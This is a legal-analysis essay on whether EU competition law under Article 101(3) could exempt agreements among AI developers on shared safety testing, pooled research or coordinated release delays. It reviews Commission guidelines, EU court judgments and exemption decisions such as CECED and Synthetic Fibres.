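A sceptic could object that the Treaty refers to *improving* production and *promoting* progress, whereas preventing someone from using an AI model to start a pandemic only keeps the world from getting worse.

The objection uses the wrong comparison, because the gain should be measured against what would happen without the agreement. Hua and Belfield define the gain this way, and the Commission uses the same comparison to assess an agreement's harm to competition. The safer tyre in the Commission's example also averts a loss. A driver who never has a puncture benefits from the tyre's puncture resistance only through a lower risk, and the Commission still accepts that resistance as an objective benefit.

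It is harder to say whether developers should get credit for reducing a danger that their own products create, because a factory that stops dumping waste into a river hasn't obviously improved anything. However, the Commission has not treated the parties' role in creating the danger as an obstacle. Tyre makers sell the tyres that might collapse, car makers sell the cars that emit carbon dioxide, and in *CECED* the Commission counted a reduction in pollution linked to the parties' own washing machines. A rule against such benefits would exclude most safety improvements, because companies usually improve the products they sell.

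The objection is stronger when applied to the baseline. Anyone can measure how often punctures happen, but developers decide how dangerous their next models will be, so they could make an agreement look valuable by describing the reckless things they would do without it. An authority should give such descriptions little weight and look at what the companies did before, including how long they tested earlier models and whether they released any despite known faults.

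The baseline should also include what the law already requires. As Felstead notes, the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce risks and report on them. An agreement merely to obey the Act adds nothing unless the developers can show that it improves compliance, but they can claim credit for tests that go beyond what the Act requires.

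Developers would also struggle to show that an agreement had worked. A safer tyre should eventually reduce recorded accidents, but if no AI catastrophe occurs, nobody will know whether the agreement prevented one. The developers would have to rely on observable results. For instance, outside testers might obtain dangerous instructions in 30 of 100 attempts before the standard and in 2 of 100 afterwards. That would be good evidence of a safer model, but the effect on the probability of a pandemic would still have to be inferred.

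### Whether a catastrophe is "non-economic"

The label "non-economic" describes how far a benefit is from the product, not how large it is, but developers could still object to applying it to the prevention of a catastrophe that would close factories and destroy savings. The Commission's reasoning gives this objection some support. In paragraph 85 of the 2004 Guidelines, it explains that society as a whole benefits when efficiencies allow companies to use fewer resources for the same output or to make something more valuable. A pandemic wastes resources on an enormous scale, so it is odd to count better-loaded trucks as an economic gain but not the avoidance of €1 billion a year in expected losses.

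But if a benefit counted as economic whenever someone could put a price on it, almost every benefit would qualify. Cleaner air, for example, prevents lost working days, and a lower crime rate raises the value of houses. Companies and judges would then be making the public-policy choices that the Commission wanted to keep out of Article 101(3).

The price is also very uncertain. If the agreement reduces the annual probability by 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the €1 billion becomes €10 million. Judges have no established method for determining which figure is right. Every other formulation that relies on the probability of catastrophe has the same uncertainty, but a large total in euros can make it easier to overlook.

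Even if lower catastrophic risk counted as a better product, a lower cost or technical progress, most of the benefit would still fall outside the relevant market. The developers would do better to identify the part of the loss that their customers would suffer as customers. After a serious incident, for example, a government might order several models offline, and businesses that had built their services on those models would have to stop work. A lower risk of such an interruption makes the product more reliable for its buyers, which is an ordinary gain in quality, but that gain is a small part of what the agreement is meant to achieve.

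### When the gain comes from weaker competition

Even a well-described benefit does not count as an efficiency gain if it comes only from the companies competing less. For example, the Commission does not count savings from the mere exercise of market power. This matters for safety agreements because the Commission's definition of market power, in paragraph 25, covers more than prices. It includes the ability to keep quality or innovation below the competitive level for a significant period. Developers that agreed to use a weak safety test and not to advertise anything better would be using market power to make their products less safe.

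Competition law generally presumes that rivalry improves products. The Commission calls competition an important long-term driver of efficiency and innovation, and it gives rivalry priority over efficiencies that a restrictive agreement might produce. Hua and Belfield think this makes it particularly hard to show that agreements meant to slow a race cause the claimed efficiencies. The argument depends on the claim that racing is harmful, which they call a conjecture. Competition law would normally presume that racing makes AI better and safer, so developers would need evidence that it makes AI less safe. Hua and Belfield also advise against claiming greater trust between labs as an efficiency, because it is too speculative.

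The presumption has some basis in the AI industry. Hua and Belfield write that AI companies must compete on responsible development, and that a company that falls short can suffer serious commercial and reputational damage. They also cite the *Consumer Detergents* case of 2011 as a warning that cooperation on an environmental goal can turn into a cartel.

The best reply is that racing between developers puts people at risk who aren't their customers. Competition improves the things customers will pay for, because a company that neglects them loses sales. Someone who might die in a pandemic but doesn't buy AI models can't respond by switching to another developer. A developer that spends three months protecting such people bears the expense and loses customers to its rivals.

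A simple example with two developers shows the problem. The figures are invented and in millions of euros.

| What the developers do | Profit of each developer | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Both test thoroughly | 10 and 10 | 5 |
| Only one tests thoroughly | 4 for the tester, 14 for the other | 20 |
| Neither tests thoroughly | 8 and 8 | 40 |

Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. It earns €14 million instead of €10 million if the other tests, and €8 million instead of €4 million if the other doesn't. Both therefore skip the tests, which is the outcome in the last row. An agreement to test would move them to the first row, raising their combined profit by €4 million and reducing the expected harm by €35 million.

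If the extra €4 million comes from softer competition, the Commission would rightly ignore it. But the €35 million comes from the testing, not from higher prices. The agreement restricts competition to bring about that testing, but that alone doesn't mean the benefit arises from the exercise of market power. The reply therefore answers the objection that the gain merely comes from reduced rivalry. It doesn't satisfy the narrow reading, because most of the €35 million goes to people outside the relevant market.

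The developers would also have to prove that their industry resembles the example. Felstead uses the same logic and describes a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. Felstead's 2026 article also quotes Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI until May 2024 and said when he resigned that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another researcher, who left OpenAI a few months later, wrote that even a responsible lab faces rivals who cut corners, which pushes everyone to speed up.

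Such statements are useful because they come from people who saw the decisions being made, but they are still opinions. Internal records would be much better evidence. For example, a developer might show that it cut a planned eight-week test to two weeks after a rival announced a launch date. Several such examples from different companies would give Hua and Belfield's conjecture more support.

Felstead is more willing than Hua and Belfield to assume that racing reduces safety, but proposes only cautious changes to the law. The US statute that protects joint research excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation", with time limits and a review process. Pooled testing and research could already fit the statute. Hua and Belfield similarly find that, under EU law, cooperation that combines resources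 is easier to defend than cooperation that merely slows a race.

### When rivals agreed to cut capacity

An agreed delay has few close precedents, but companies in struggling industries have sometimes agreed to cut production or shut plants, arguing that this would benefit the industry.

In the late 1970s Europe's synthetic fibre producers had more factories than they needed. Major producers agreed in 1978 to reduce the surplus, but the agreement met objections, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of the UK Parliament. In October 1982 they signed a new agreement to cut capacity in the European Economic Community by half a million tonnes, according to a minister in Hansard (1983).

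In *Synthetic Fibres* (*Commission Decision of 4 July 1984*), the European Commission exempted the new agreement. It reasoned that the producers would close loss-making plants, concentrate on more efficient ones and become competitive again. It also thought that coordinated closures would make it easier to retrain and redeploy workers. Individual producers should normally decide for themselves when to close a plant, but the Commission found that market forces had failed to bring about the necessary cuts.

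Part of that gain is a cost efficiency. Five identical plants running at 60% of capacity make as much as three running at full capacity, so closing two saves their fixed costs without reducing output. The 2004 Guidelines still recognise better use of capacity as an efficiency. The producers' return to profit is weaker evidence of efficiency, because higher profits can also come from higher prices.

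Irish beef processors later made a similar argument with less success. A 1998 study concluded that the industry needed to shrink from 22 processors to between four and six to become profitable, according to FoodNavigator's *ECJ hands anti-competition verdict to Irish beef processors* (2008). In 2002 the processors formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS). Some agreed to leave the industry, and those that stayed would compensate them through a levy on each head of cattle. Just Food reported that the scheme was meant to cut production by 25% and raise prices.

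In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that an agreement between beef processors to reduce capacity restricted competition by object, even though the processors wanted to solve a crisis in their industry. An agreement can have the object of restricting competition even if it also pursues a legitimate aim, and the Court left arguments about that aim to the exemption. The European Commission (2008) welcomed the judgment as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are "hardcore" restrictions. According to the Commission, such restrictions generally create no objective economic benefit, so the classification also makes the first condition of the exemption harder to meet.

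The judgment doesn't overrule *Synthetic Fibres*, because the Court was interpreting the prohibition, not deciding whether the processors qualified for an exemption. The headnote to *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak* (2008), the advisory opinion in the case, lists economies of scale alongside the exemption. The Irish High Court could have decided whether running slaughterhouses closer to capacity was an efficiency gain, but BIDS withdrew its claim for exemption in 2011, before the court ruled, according to the CCPC's *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*.

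The fibre producers could claim that their agreement would use capacity more efficiently. The leading AI developers can't make that argument for an agreed delay, because they have no excess capacity. If they stopped training models for six months without using their chips for other work, expensive equipment would stand idle and the cost of each model would rise.

*Synthetic Fibres* is more useful as an example of the Commission accepting that competition had failed to produce an improvement. Each fibre producer had reason to keep its plants open and wait for others to close theirs, much as an AI developer has reason to keep racing while its rivals do. But the fibre producers were losing money themselves, so solving the problem made their own production more efficient. In an AI race, most of the expected harm falls on outsiders, which strengthens the case for intervention but makes lower risk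 harder to count as an efficiency gain under the narrow reading.

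## What the Court's judgments from Metro to MasterCard allow

A Commission notice cannot change what the Treaty means, so a developer who wants to go beyond the narrow reading needs a judgment from the EU courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), long known as the European Court of Justice, has the final say on EU law. Below it, the General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance, hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions.

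Most of the relevant cases began as challenges to Commission decisions. The judges checked the Commission's legal reasoning and looked for manifest errors, but did not redo its economic assessment. Their judgments establish that the Commission was allowed to count certain benefits. The EU courts have seldom decided whether a national judge who applies Article 101(3) today must count the same benefits.

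### The 1966 test for an improvement

The basic test for the first condition comes from the European Court of Justice's *Grundig v Consten* (1966), which lawyers usually call *Consten and Grundig*. Grundig, a German maker of radios and televisions, had made Consten its only distributor in France. Grundig's distributors elsewhere promised not to sell into France, and Consten registered one of Grundig's trademarks so that it could sue anyone else who imported the products. A competitor, UNEF, imported them anyway. The Commission refused to exempt the arrangement, and the Court upheld the refusal.

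The companies argued that Consten needed protection from imports to plan its orders, provide guarantees and recover the cost of launching the brand. The Court answered that an improvement in production or distribution must bring "appreciable objective advantages" that make up for the harm to competition, so not every benefit to the parties counts. Uncertain sales are a risk in any business, and UNEF was already offering guarantees and repairs without damaging Grundig's reputation. The Court also dismissed the argument that Consten would not have accepted the deal without protection, because the argument had nothing to do with better distribution.

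If AI developers promised each other to keep their safety test scores secret, the promise wouldn't make any model safer. They may be tempted to defend it with the same argument, that they could not have agreed on the tests without it.

A supporter of the broad reading would point out that the Court wrote "objective", not "economic". The Court used the word to exclude the parties' private interests, and a lower risk of a pandemic is objective in that sense because it exists whatever the developers think of it. But the case was about distributing consumer electronics, and nobody had claimed a benefit to society. The Court set out how to examine a benefit but left open which kinds qualify, so its test neither excludes safety at the outset nor includes it.

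### Stable employment in Metro and Remia

The main authority for wider benefits is the CJEU's *Metro v Commission* (1977), now called *Metro I*. SABA, a German manufacturer of televisions, radios and tape recorders, sold only through dealers it had approved. Its wholesalers had to sign supply contracts six months ahead, keep stocks and reach a turnover that SABA considered adequate. Metro, a self-service wholesaler, wanted to sell SABA's products but didn't meet the conditions. It challenged the Commission's decision to exempt the parts of the system that restricted competition.

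Metro argued that the Commission had misused its powers, because the competition rules protect consumers, not manufacturers and dealers who want comfortable prices. In paragraphs 20 and 21, the Court replied that the Treaty requires "workable competition", meaning enough competition to achieve the Treaty's objectives. It took the existence of the exemption to show that workable competition could be reconciled with "objectives of a different nature", provided that the restrictions were essential to those objectives and did not eliminate competition.

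On the broad reading, the Court accepted here that other aims may justify restricting competition. Brook calls the judgment groundbreaking but somewhat vague, and infers from its wording that the aim must be an objective of the Treaties. The Commission didn't observe that limit in later decisions. For example, it considered employment before the Treaties listed it as an objective. Developers would be unwise to expect a court to be as lenient.

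The surrounding sentences support a narrower interpretation. Just before the phrase "objectives of a different nature", the Court explained that price competition is not the only effective kind. Just after it, the Court gave the example of keeping specialist dealers in business alongside newer kinds of shop, in the interests of consumers. The phrase may therefore mean little more than good service and a choice of shops, which are very different from public health.

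Paragraph 43 is more useful to developers because the Court applied the first condition itself there. It first listed ordinary gains: steadier supplies, more variety, and compensation for wholesalers who did repairs under guarantee. It then said that supply forecasts help to stabilise employment, which came within the objectives of the exemption "since it improves the general conditions of production", especially when the market is weak.

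The result would probably have been the same without the Court's sentence about employment, so Brook goes too far in concluding that stable employment justified the exemption. The Court mentioned employment last, after gains in distribution that seem sufficient on their own. When it turned to the consumers' share of the benefit, it relied on regular supplies and did not mention jobs.

Defenders of the narrow reading also stress the word "since". They would say the Court counted stable employment because it was good for production, not because unemployment is a social evil. This is a fair interpretation of the sentence, but it doesn't reconcile *Metro I* with the Commission's 2004 Guidelines. The Court didn't ask whether steady jobs at SABA made its televisions cheaper or better, and "general conditions of production" covers more than the cost and quality of one product.

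A developer could argue that reducing catastrophic risk improves the general conditions of production. A severe pandemic would keep workers at home, close factories and interrupt the supply of chips and electricity. If steadier employment at one television manufacturer, SABA, improves those conditions, avoiding such a disaster ought to improve them far more. But the causal link is weaker, because SABA's forecasts affected its own factories directly and within months, whereas a safety test affects industry at large only if it prevents a disaster that might never have happened.

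SABA also had only 5% to 10% of sales in Germany and faced strong competition from other brands. The Court warned that the outcome might differ if similar distribution systems spread and drove out self-service wholesalers. A safety agreement among all the leading AI developers would leave much less competition outside it.

In *Remia v Commission*, eight years later, the companies put employment at the centre of their case. Advocate General Lenz (1985) set out the facts. Nutricia, a Dutch maker of baby food, owned two loss-making businesses, Remia and Luycks. It sold Remia in 1979 and promised the buyer that neither Nutricia nor Luycks would compete in sauces in the Netherlands for ten years. It then sold Luycks, still bound by the promise, to a subsidiary of the American food group Campbell. The Commission accepted four years as necessary to transfer the business and refused to exempt the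 other six. The companies replied that the agreement protected between 230 and 250 jobs.

In *Remia BV v. Commission of the European Communities*, the Court repeated that employment falls within the exemption's objectives because it improves the general conditions of production, according to the case's entry in ETUCLEX, the European Trade Union Confederation's legal database. The entry presents this as the Court taking social aspects into account. The Court did accept employment as a relevant kind of benefit, but it still upheld the refusal to exempt the longer ban.

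The benefit itself was also uncertain, because jobs saved at one company might have been lost at the other. Lenz recorded that Luycks's successor company told the Court it was losing money and might not survive unless it could return to the sauce market. Similarly, if a safety agreement delays releases and customers move to a non-signatory that tests its models less carefully, the signatories' own models become safer but the total risk may rise.

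### Wider benefits as extra weight

The Ford and Volkswagen people carrier case shows how little a wider benefit may contribute to an exemption, even one that survives a court challenge. The two companies planned a joint factory at Setúbal in Portugal. Matra, which made the Renault Espace and had just under half the market, challenged the Commission's exemption. The Commission had noted in its decision that the factory was the largest foreign investment ever made in Portugal and would reduce regional disparities. It conceded that these benefits would not be enough for an exemption unless the four conditions were met, but said it had taken them into account.

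In court, the Commission's lawyers went further and argued that employment and regional policy could count towards economic and technical progress. The Court of First Instance did not decide that question in *Matra Hachette SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1994). It called the arguments about social and regional progress irrelevant because the Commission had not relied on them when it applied the first condition in its decision. A better manufacturing process and a better vehicle were enough to meet that condition. The Commission had considered the factory's wider effects "only supererogatorily", meaning that the decision would have been the same without them.

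The judges did not say that the Commission was wrong to mention the wider effects, or that those effects could ever change the outcome. Developers who already qualify for exemption because they share the cost of safety tests can add that the tests reduce catastrophic AI risk, but *Matra Hachette* does not support exempting an agreement on that ground if it would not otherwise qualify.

Other parts of the judgment are more helpful. The Court of First Instance confirmed that any practice can in principle be exempted, so even developers who agreed on a delay could try to satisfy the four conditions. It also accepted the new vehicle as a technical improvement because the vehicle combined techniques that manufacturers had previously used separately on different models. Developers who combine known safeguards in one system could therefore claim technical progress without inventing a new safeguard.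 When the court considered the benefit to consumers, it refused to compare the project with other ways the companies might have entered the market, because that comparison belongs to the third condition. An objection that each developer could test its models alone also belongs to the third condition.

*Métropole télévision*, a 1996 judgment of the same court, contains the most generous phrase. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of mainly public broadcasters, jointly bought television rights to sports events for its members. The Commission exempted the system in 1993, and several commercial broadcasters, including Métropole télévision, challenged the exemption. The court said that the Commission could rely on public interest considerations as part of an overall assessment, but it annulled the exemption, partly because the Commission had not shown why the public interest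 required exclusive rights.

The term "public interest" is not tied to a market, and preventing an engineered pandemic is an obvious example of it. But the remark comes from the lower court, the reference to an overall assessment suggests that the public interest is one factor among several, and the side that relied on it lost. The court kept insisting on proper reasons in the dispute that followed. According to a later judgment on BAILII, the EBU again rejected M6's applications for membership, the Commission dismissed M6's complaint, and in 2001 the court annulled the dismissal because the Commission had not explained it adequately. Developers who cite the public interest would have to explain why it requires this particular restriction. The public's interest in testing for biological misuse is easy to explain, but it is much harder to explain why protecting that interest requires rivals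 to agree on the same release date.

### Benefits that are uncertain and lie in the future

Much of the benefit of AI safety lies in the future and is uncertain. The closest judgment on this point concerns medicines that wholesalers bought in Spain and resold in countries where prices were higher. In 1998 GlaxoSmithKline introduced a higher price for medicines that its Spanish wholesalers would export. It argued that the resale trade reduced the money it could spend on research. The Commission refused an exemption in 2001. The Court of First Instance annulled the refusal in 2006 because the Commission had not examined the company's evidence properly, and the Court of Justice upheld that part of the judgment in 2009.

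Brook takes the case to mean that future benefits to society as a whole may justify a restriction, since the courts held that the Commission should consider the promotion of pharmaceutical innovation. The Court of Justice also recognised that an exemption decision can involve forecasting, and that the advantage need only be sufficiently likely. The lower court added that advantages may arise outside the relevant market, as it had held in *Compagnie Générale Maritime*.

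In *GlaxoSmithKline*, both courts took seriously an argument close to one that the Commission rejects in its 2004 Guidelines, which treat research paid for by higher profits as too remote a benefit. Neither court treated the number of steps between the higher price and the new medicine as a reason to reject the argument. The Commission had to look at the evidence for each step. This helps developers, whose claims also involve several steps.

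Brook's description, "society as a whole", may be too broad, though. A new medicine is a better product that patients will eventually use, so it is a conventional efficiency gain that arrives late. GlaxoSmithKline's victory was also limited. The courts found only that the Commission had not dealt adequately with the argument that the company's pricing would lead to more research, not that the argument was correct.

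For AI, the difficult question is whether the reduction in risk or the prevention of a catastrophe has to be sufficiently likely. Suppose that a testing standard would reduce the annual probability of an engineered pandemic from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and that the evidence makes this reduction 80% likely. The developers have then shown that the standard will probably lower the risk, but they cannot show that it will probably prevent a pandemic, because in almost every year there would have been no pandemic anyway. Treating the lower risk as the advantage is more sensible, and it matches the Commission's treatment of the puncture-resistant tyre. But the Court of Justice did not have to choose between the two approaches in a case about medicines, and a sceptical judge could still find a change of 1 in 10,000 too small to be "appreciable" unless the developers also proved how bad the pandemic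 would be.

*GlaxoSmithKline* also involved a conflict between people at different times, since buyers at the time would have lost cheaper imports so that later patients could have new medicines. Galli and Santoni describe a similar choice for sustainability, between more products and lower prices for today's consumers and better living conditions for tomorrow's. An agreed delay makes today's customers wait so that people in future are safer. The *GlaxoSmithKline* judgment suggests that the timing alone does not disqualify the benefit.

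### Benefits to other people and in other markets

*Asnef-Equifax* (2006) deals with agreements that help consumers as a group but leave some worse off. Spanish lenders had set up a register to share information about borrowers' credit histories. An association of bank customers objected, and the Spanish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice for guidance. Some borrowers would pay more or be unable to get a loan because of the register. The Court held that this was not decisive, because the effect on all consumers in the relevant markets mattered, not the effect on each of them. It added that such a register could help prevent people from taking on too much debt and could make more credit available overall.

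Brook includes the case among those in which the Court accepted that indirect and non-economic benefits could justify an exemption. But the case also fits the narrow reading well. Excessive debt is a social problem as well as a financial one, but the borrowers who avoid it are the lenders' own customers, and the Court described the advantages as economic.

*Asnef-Equifax* is a good precedent for one kind of safety agreement. Developers might share a register of customers whose accounts they had closed for seeking help with biological weapons, much as lenders share information about borrowers who don't repay. Some legitimate researchers would lose access by mistake. Under *Asnef-Equifax*, their loss would not by itself defeat the exemption, as long as consumers as a group were better off. The developers would still have to show how a register that mainly protects the public makes AI customers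 better off.

*MasterCard* (2014) is the most serious obstacle to relying on benefits that go to outsiders. When somebody pays by card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the cardholder's bank. MasterCard's member banks had a common default fee, which raised what shops paid. The Commission found that this restricted competition in the market where banks sell card services to shops. MasterCard replied that the fee paid for benefits to cardholders, and that shops and cardholders used the same payment system.

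The Court of Justice agreed that a judge should look at the whole system, including advantages in a "separate but connected" market. But advantages for cardholders could not on their own compensate for harm to shops. There had to be appreciable objective advantages in the market where competition had suffered, particularly because shops and cardholders were not substantially the same consumers. Brook considers this more restrictive than the approach in *GlaxoSmithKline*.

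The market-linked reading draws heavily on this judgment, under which a safety agreement faces two difficulties. The first is showing that the markets are connected. Every card payment needs both a cardholder and a shop, so their markets are plainly connected. But people who might die in a pandemic are not the other side of the market for AI models, and many of them buy nothing linked to that market. The markets for cyber insurance or network security would be easier to connect to it.

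The other difficulty is that the companies waiting for a safer model must gain something themselves. Developers could rely on the lower risk that a government orders models offline after an incident. Once they had proved an appreciable gain of that kind, they could ask the court to count benefits elsewhere too. The Court did not say how large the customers' own gain must be compared with the rest. If a modest gain is enough for the other benefits to count, a well-designed testing standard could meet the *MasterCard* requirement, but if customers must be fully compensated, the benefits to everyone else become almost irrelevant.

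In *MasterCard*, the Court based its conclusion on the requirement of appreciable objective advantages, the general test from *Consten and Grundig*. A supporter of the broad reading might answer, correctly, that the case concerned ordinary commercial benefits and did not overrule *Metro I*. But it is hard to see why the general test should not apply to a benefit that serves a Treaty objective.

### Why there are so few answers

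The Court has rarely had to decide which benefits count. Brook records 96 instances from 1958 to 2017 in which the EU courts discussed the exemption, and classifies them by the kind of benefit the courts examined. Only nine involved a clearly non-economic benefit, and in 50 the courts did not make the kind of benefit clear. National courts can ask the Court of Justice to interpret EU law, but only 12 of the 96 instances came from such requests.

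Until 2004 national courts had little reason to ask the Court about Article 101(3), because only the Commission could grant exemptions. Since then, according to scholars Brook cites, they have tended not to refer questions that the Commission's guidelines already cover. The guidelines may therefore have kept cases from reaching the Court in which it could have corrected them. After the period Brook studied, the Court returned to the exemption in its football rulings, from *Superleague* in 2023 to *RRC Sports*.

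Brook doesn't interpret the silence as support for the Commission. Since 2004 the EU courts have upheld older decisions in which the Commission took account of sport, the environment and financial services, and the General Court said in the CISAC litigation that culture is relevant. The Court of Justice has also drawn a parallel with the free movement rules, under which Member States may restrict trade for reasons such as public health. In *Football Association Premier League* (2011), it rejected a justification under those rules for an exclusive broadcasting licence, then refused an exemption for the same reasons.

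That parallel would help developers, since public health and public security are among the best-established reasons for restricting free movement. But the Court used it to reject a claim. The failure of one argument under both sets of rules doesn't prove that an argument accepted under free movement law will also be accepted under competition law. Free movement law also applies mainly to government measures. It gives governments some freedom to decide how much risk their populations should bear, and a group of AI companies has no obvious claim to the same freedom.

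### The dispute among scholars

Scholars disagree about how to interpret this record. Giorgio Monti's 2002 article *Article 81 EC and Public Policy* defended a role for other EU policies in applying the competition rules. Christopher Townley's 2009 book of the same title argued for weighing public policy openly. Ben Van Rompuy's 2012 book argued that economic efficiency is not the sole concern of modern antitrust policy. Brook cites both Townley and Van Rompuy for the view that the EU courts have not fully endorsed the Commission's narrower approach.

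Okeoghene Odudu argued in *The Boundaries of EC Competition Law* (2006) that what is now Article 101 is about economic efficiency alone. On his account, Article 101(1) deals with agreements that stop goods from going to people who would pay more than the goods cost to make, and Article 101(3) asks whether the agreement saves enough resources in production to make up for that loss. Under this approach, shared safety tests could qualify because they cost less than separate ones, but a social benefit such as a lower risk of a pandemic would not be enough on its own.

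Part of the disagreement is about institutions. Defenders of an economic test worry that competition authorities and judges have neither the expertise nor the mandate to trade competition against other public goals. Germany's competition authority has likewise said that other economic and social goals are important but that achieving them is not its job. Brook reports that the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, in a 2017 ruling on timber sales, refused to consider forest management, climate or clean air under the exemption. A safety agreement would be even harder to judge, because the court would have to weigh a few months' delay against a very uncertain probability of disaster.

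The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the Treaty excludes such benefits. A judge who refuses to consider the risk also makes a choice, in effect valuing its reduction at zero. The wording of *Metro I* better supports Monti, Townley and Van Rompuy, but Odudu's approach is closer to the results, because the companies that won an exemption could generally point to a conventional economic gain.

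Galli and Santoni take a position between the two camps. They think the Treaties create a limited opening for sustainability, which the exemption's evidence requirements constrain, and that competition law can support regulation but not replace it. This describes the judgments well. The companies in *Remia* failed even though employment was a relevant benefit, and the judges annulled the exemption in *Métropole télévision* because nobody had shown why the public interest required the restriction. In *GlaxoSmithKline* the outcome depended on evidence that the Commission had neglected. The judges in these cases never rejected a benefit merely because it was non-economic.

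### How far the judgments support a safety agreement

In these judgments, the Court never accepted a non-economic benefit as sufficient on its own. Whenever it upheld an exemption, the companies had also improved a product, its production or its distribution. A developer whose only argument is that its agreement reduces catastrophic risk would be asking a court to go further than any of these judgments.

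*Metro I* offers the best support for going further. It is a Court of Justice judgment, and in applying the first condition the Court accepted a benefit that did not have to make SABA's televisions cheaper or better. *GlaxoSmithKline* is the best judgment to cite alongside it, because it allows for uncertain future benefits. Developers would then need evidence of a gain for their own customers to satisfy *MasterCard*.

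Pooled safety research hardly needs the argument that reduced catastrophic risk is an efficiency gain, since new methods and lower costs are conventional gains. A shared pre-release testing standard depends more on that argument and has a reasonable chance of succeeding with it, because the tests can make the product more reliable for customers and produce measurable evidence of lower risk.

The judgments give the least support to an agreed delay. SABA had to organise supplies, and Ford and Volkswagen had to build a factory, whereas the developers would promise to stop certain work for a time. The closest parallel is the promise in *Remia* to stay out of the sauce market. The jobs that promise was supposed to protect did not justify the part of it that lasted longer than necessary.

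## What past exemption decisions accepted

Until May 2004 the Commission had to explain in each exemption decision why the agreement met the first condition, so these decisions contain detail that the EU courts' judgments lack. The decisions don't bind a court or a national authority. But the wording of the Treaty hasn't changed since, and a developer can fairly ask why it should now be read more narrowly.

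### The washing machine agreement

The main precedent is *CECED*, the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000). In 1997, members of CECED, a European association of household appliance makers, agreed to stop making or importing washing machines in categories D to G of the EU's energy label, apart from a few types such as very small machines. The signatories held about 90% of the market, and later 95%. The decision is dated 24 January 1999, but the EU's Economic and Social Committee, EESC (2004), dates it to January 2000. The later date fits Agence Europe's news report of 11 February 2000, *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000).

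The agreement was a serious restriction. It would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995, although categories D to G made up only 10% to 11% of sales by 1997. Raising a machine to category C cost its maker between €6.30 and €60, and the European Commission expected the cheapest machines to become more expensive. The Commission found that the agreement had the object of restricting competition, because rivals had taken joint control of a feature on which they used to compete.

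The Commission exempted the agreement anyway. A shared pre-release testing standard would be much the same, since it would set a common minimum for one characteristic of the product and nearly the whole industry would sign up. *CECED* is good evidence that neither feature rules out an exemption. It is much weaker support for exempting an agreed delay. The Commission noted that the manufacturers would in principle replace the withdrawn machines with more efficient ones, so output need not fall, whereas a delay gives customers nothing in exchange until it ends.

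On the first condition, the Commission first considered the energy use of new machines, which would be at least 15% to 20% lower than that of the 1994 models. CECED estimated that washing machines in the EU would consume 7.5 terawatt-hours less electricity in 2015, compared with total consumption of 38 terawatt-hours in 1995. A machine that needs less electricity for the same wash is technically more efficient, as even defenders of the narrow reading would accept.

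Lower electricity consumption also means less pollution from power stations, and the European Commission reasoned that washing machines providing the same service with less pollution were *economically* more efficient. It did not ask whether buyers cared about the pollution. A developer could similarly argue that a model which does the same work with less danger to the public is more efficient. However, the change that reduced pollution also lowered the buyer's electricity bill, while a safeguard against biological misuse saves an ordinary customer no money.

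The Commission measured the gain against past progress. The average machine's energy use had fallen by 40% between 1978 and 1994 without any agreement. At that rate, a further 20% reduction would take eight years, and the agreement was supposed to achieve it in four. AI developers could use the same method if they had several years of comparable test results from before their agreement. Such a trend would be harder to manipulate than a developer's account of how much risk it would have taken without the agreement.

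### The price of the pollution

CECED estimated that the agreement would reduce emissions in 2010 by 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 17,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and 6,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide. The European Commission valued carbon dioxide at €41 to €61 a tonne, sulphur dioxide at €4,000 to €7,000 and nitrous oxide at €3,000 to €5,000. At those values, the reductions would be worth between €230 million and €360 million for the year, with about three-fifths of that from carbon dioxide.

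The Commission concluded that the benefits to society as a whole were more than seven times the extra cost of buying the machines. It called its assumptions reasonable but did not list them, so readers cannot recalculate the ratio from the decision alone. It also conceded in a footnote that its pollution prices might need revision. But its highest price for each pollutant was less than double its lowest, so a sceptic who used the lowest prices would still have found a large benefit.

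Catastrophic AI risk has no such range. In the earlier example of a €10 trillion catastrophe, the agreement was worth anything from €10 million to €1 billion a year, depending on the estimated change in probability. No rule requires benefits to be seven times the costs, but if an authority wanted the same margin as in *CECED*, the higher figure would justify about €140 million a year in extra costs to customers and the lower one only €1.4 million. Developers who copied the Commission's method would need to narrow the range to get a useful result.

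The makers' reporting system would be easier to copy. Each manufacturer gave its sales figures to an independent consultant, who shared only the combined figures with competitors. EESC names PricewaterhouseCoopers as the trusted third party and lists reports to the Commission for each year from 2000 to 2003. An outside body could collect AI safety test results in the same way. This would give an authority verifiable evidence without revealing to rivals how far a new model had progressed.

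### Whether the environmental benefit was necessary

After giving the seven-to-one ratio, the European Commission added that the environmental results would give users a fair share of the benefit even if individual buyers gained nothing. This is the most important sentence in the decision for AI safety. Taken literally, it means that customers receive a fair share even if all they get from a testing standard is the same lower chance of dying in a pandemic as everyone else.

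The sentence about society was hypothetical, however, because the buyers did gain. They would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, and a washing machine lasted 12 years on average. Even without the environmental benefit, the makers could have pointed to a more efficient product that paid for itself, which easily satisfies the narrow reading. In its concluding paragraph, the Commission relied on the gain in energy efficiency, the ratio of benefits to costs, and the buyers' return on their money, without saying which of them would have been enough. The sentence about society also concerns the second condition, so it supports the broad reading of the first only indirectly.

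The environmental benefit mattered more when the Commission asked whether the ban was indispensable. The EU's energy label already told buyers how efficient each machine was. If efficient machines saved their owners so much money, informed buyers could have chosen them without any agreement between the makers. The Commission answered that buyers don't consider "external costs", meaning the harm that pollution does to others, so better information would not have produced all the environmental gains. This answer depends on counting harm to others when assessing the agreement.

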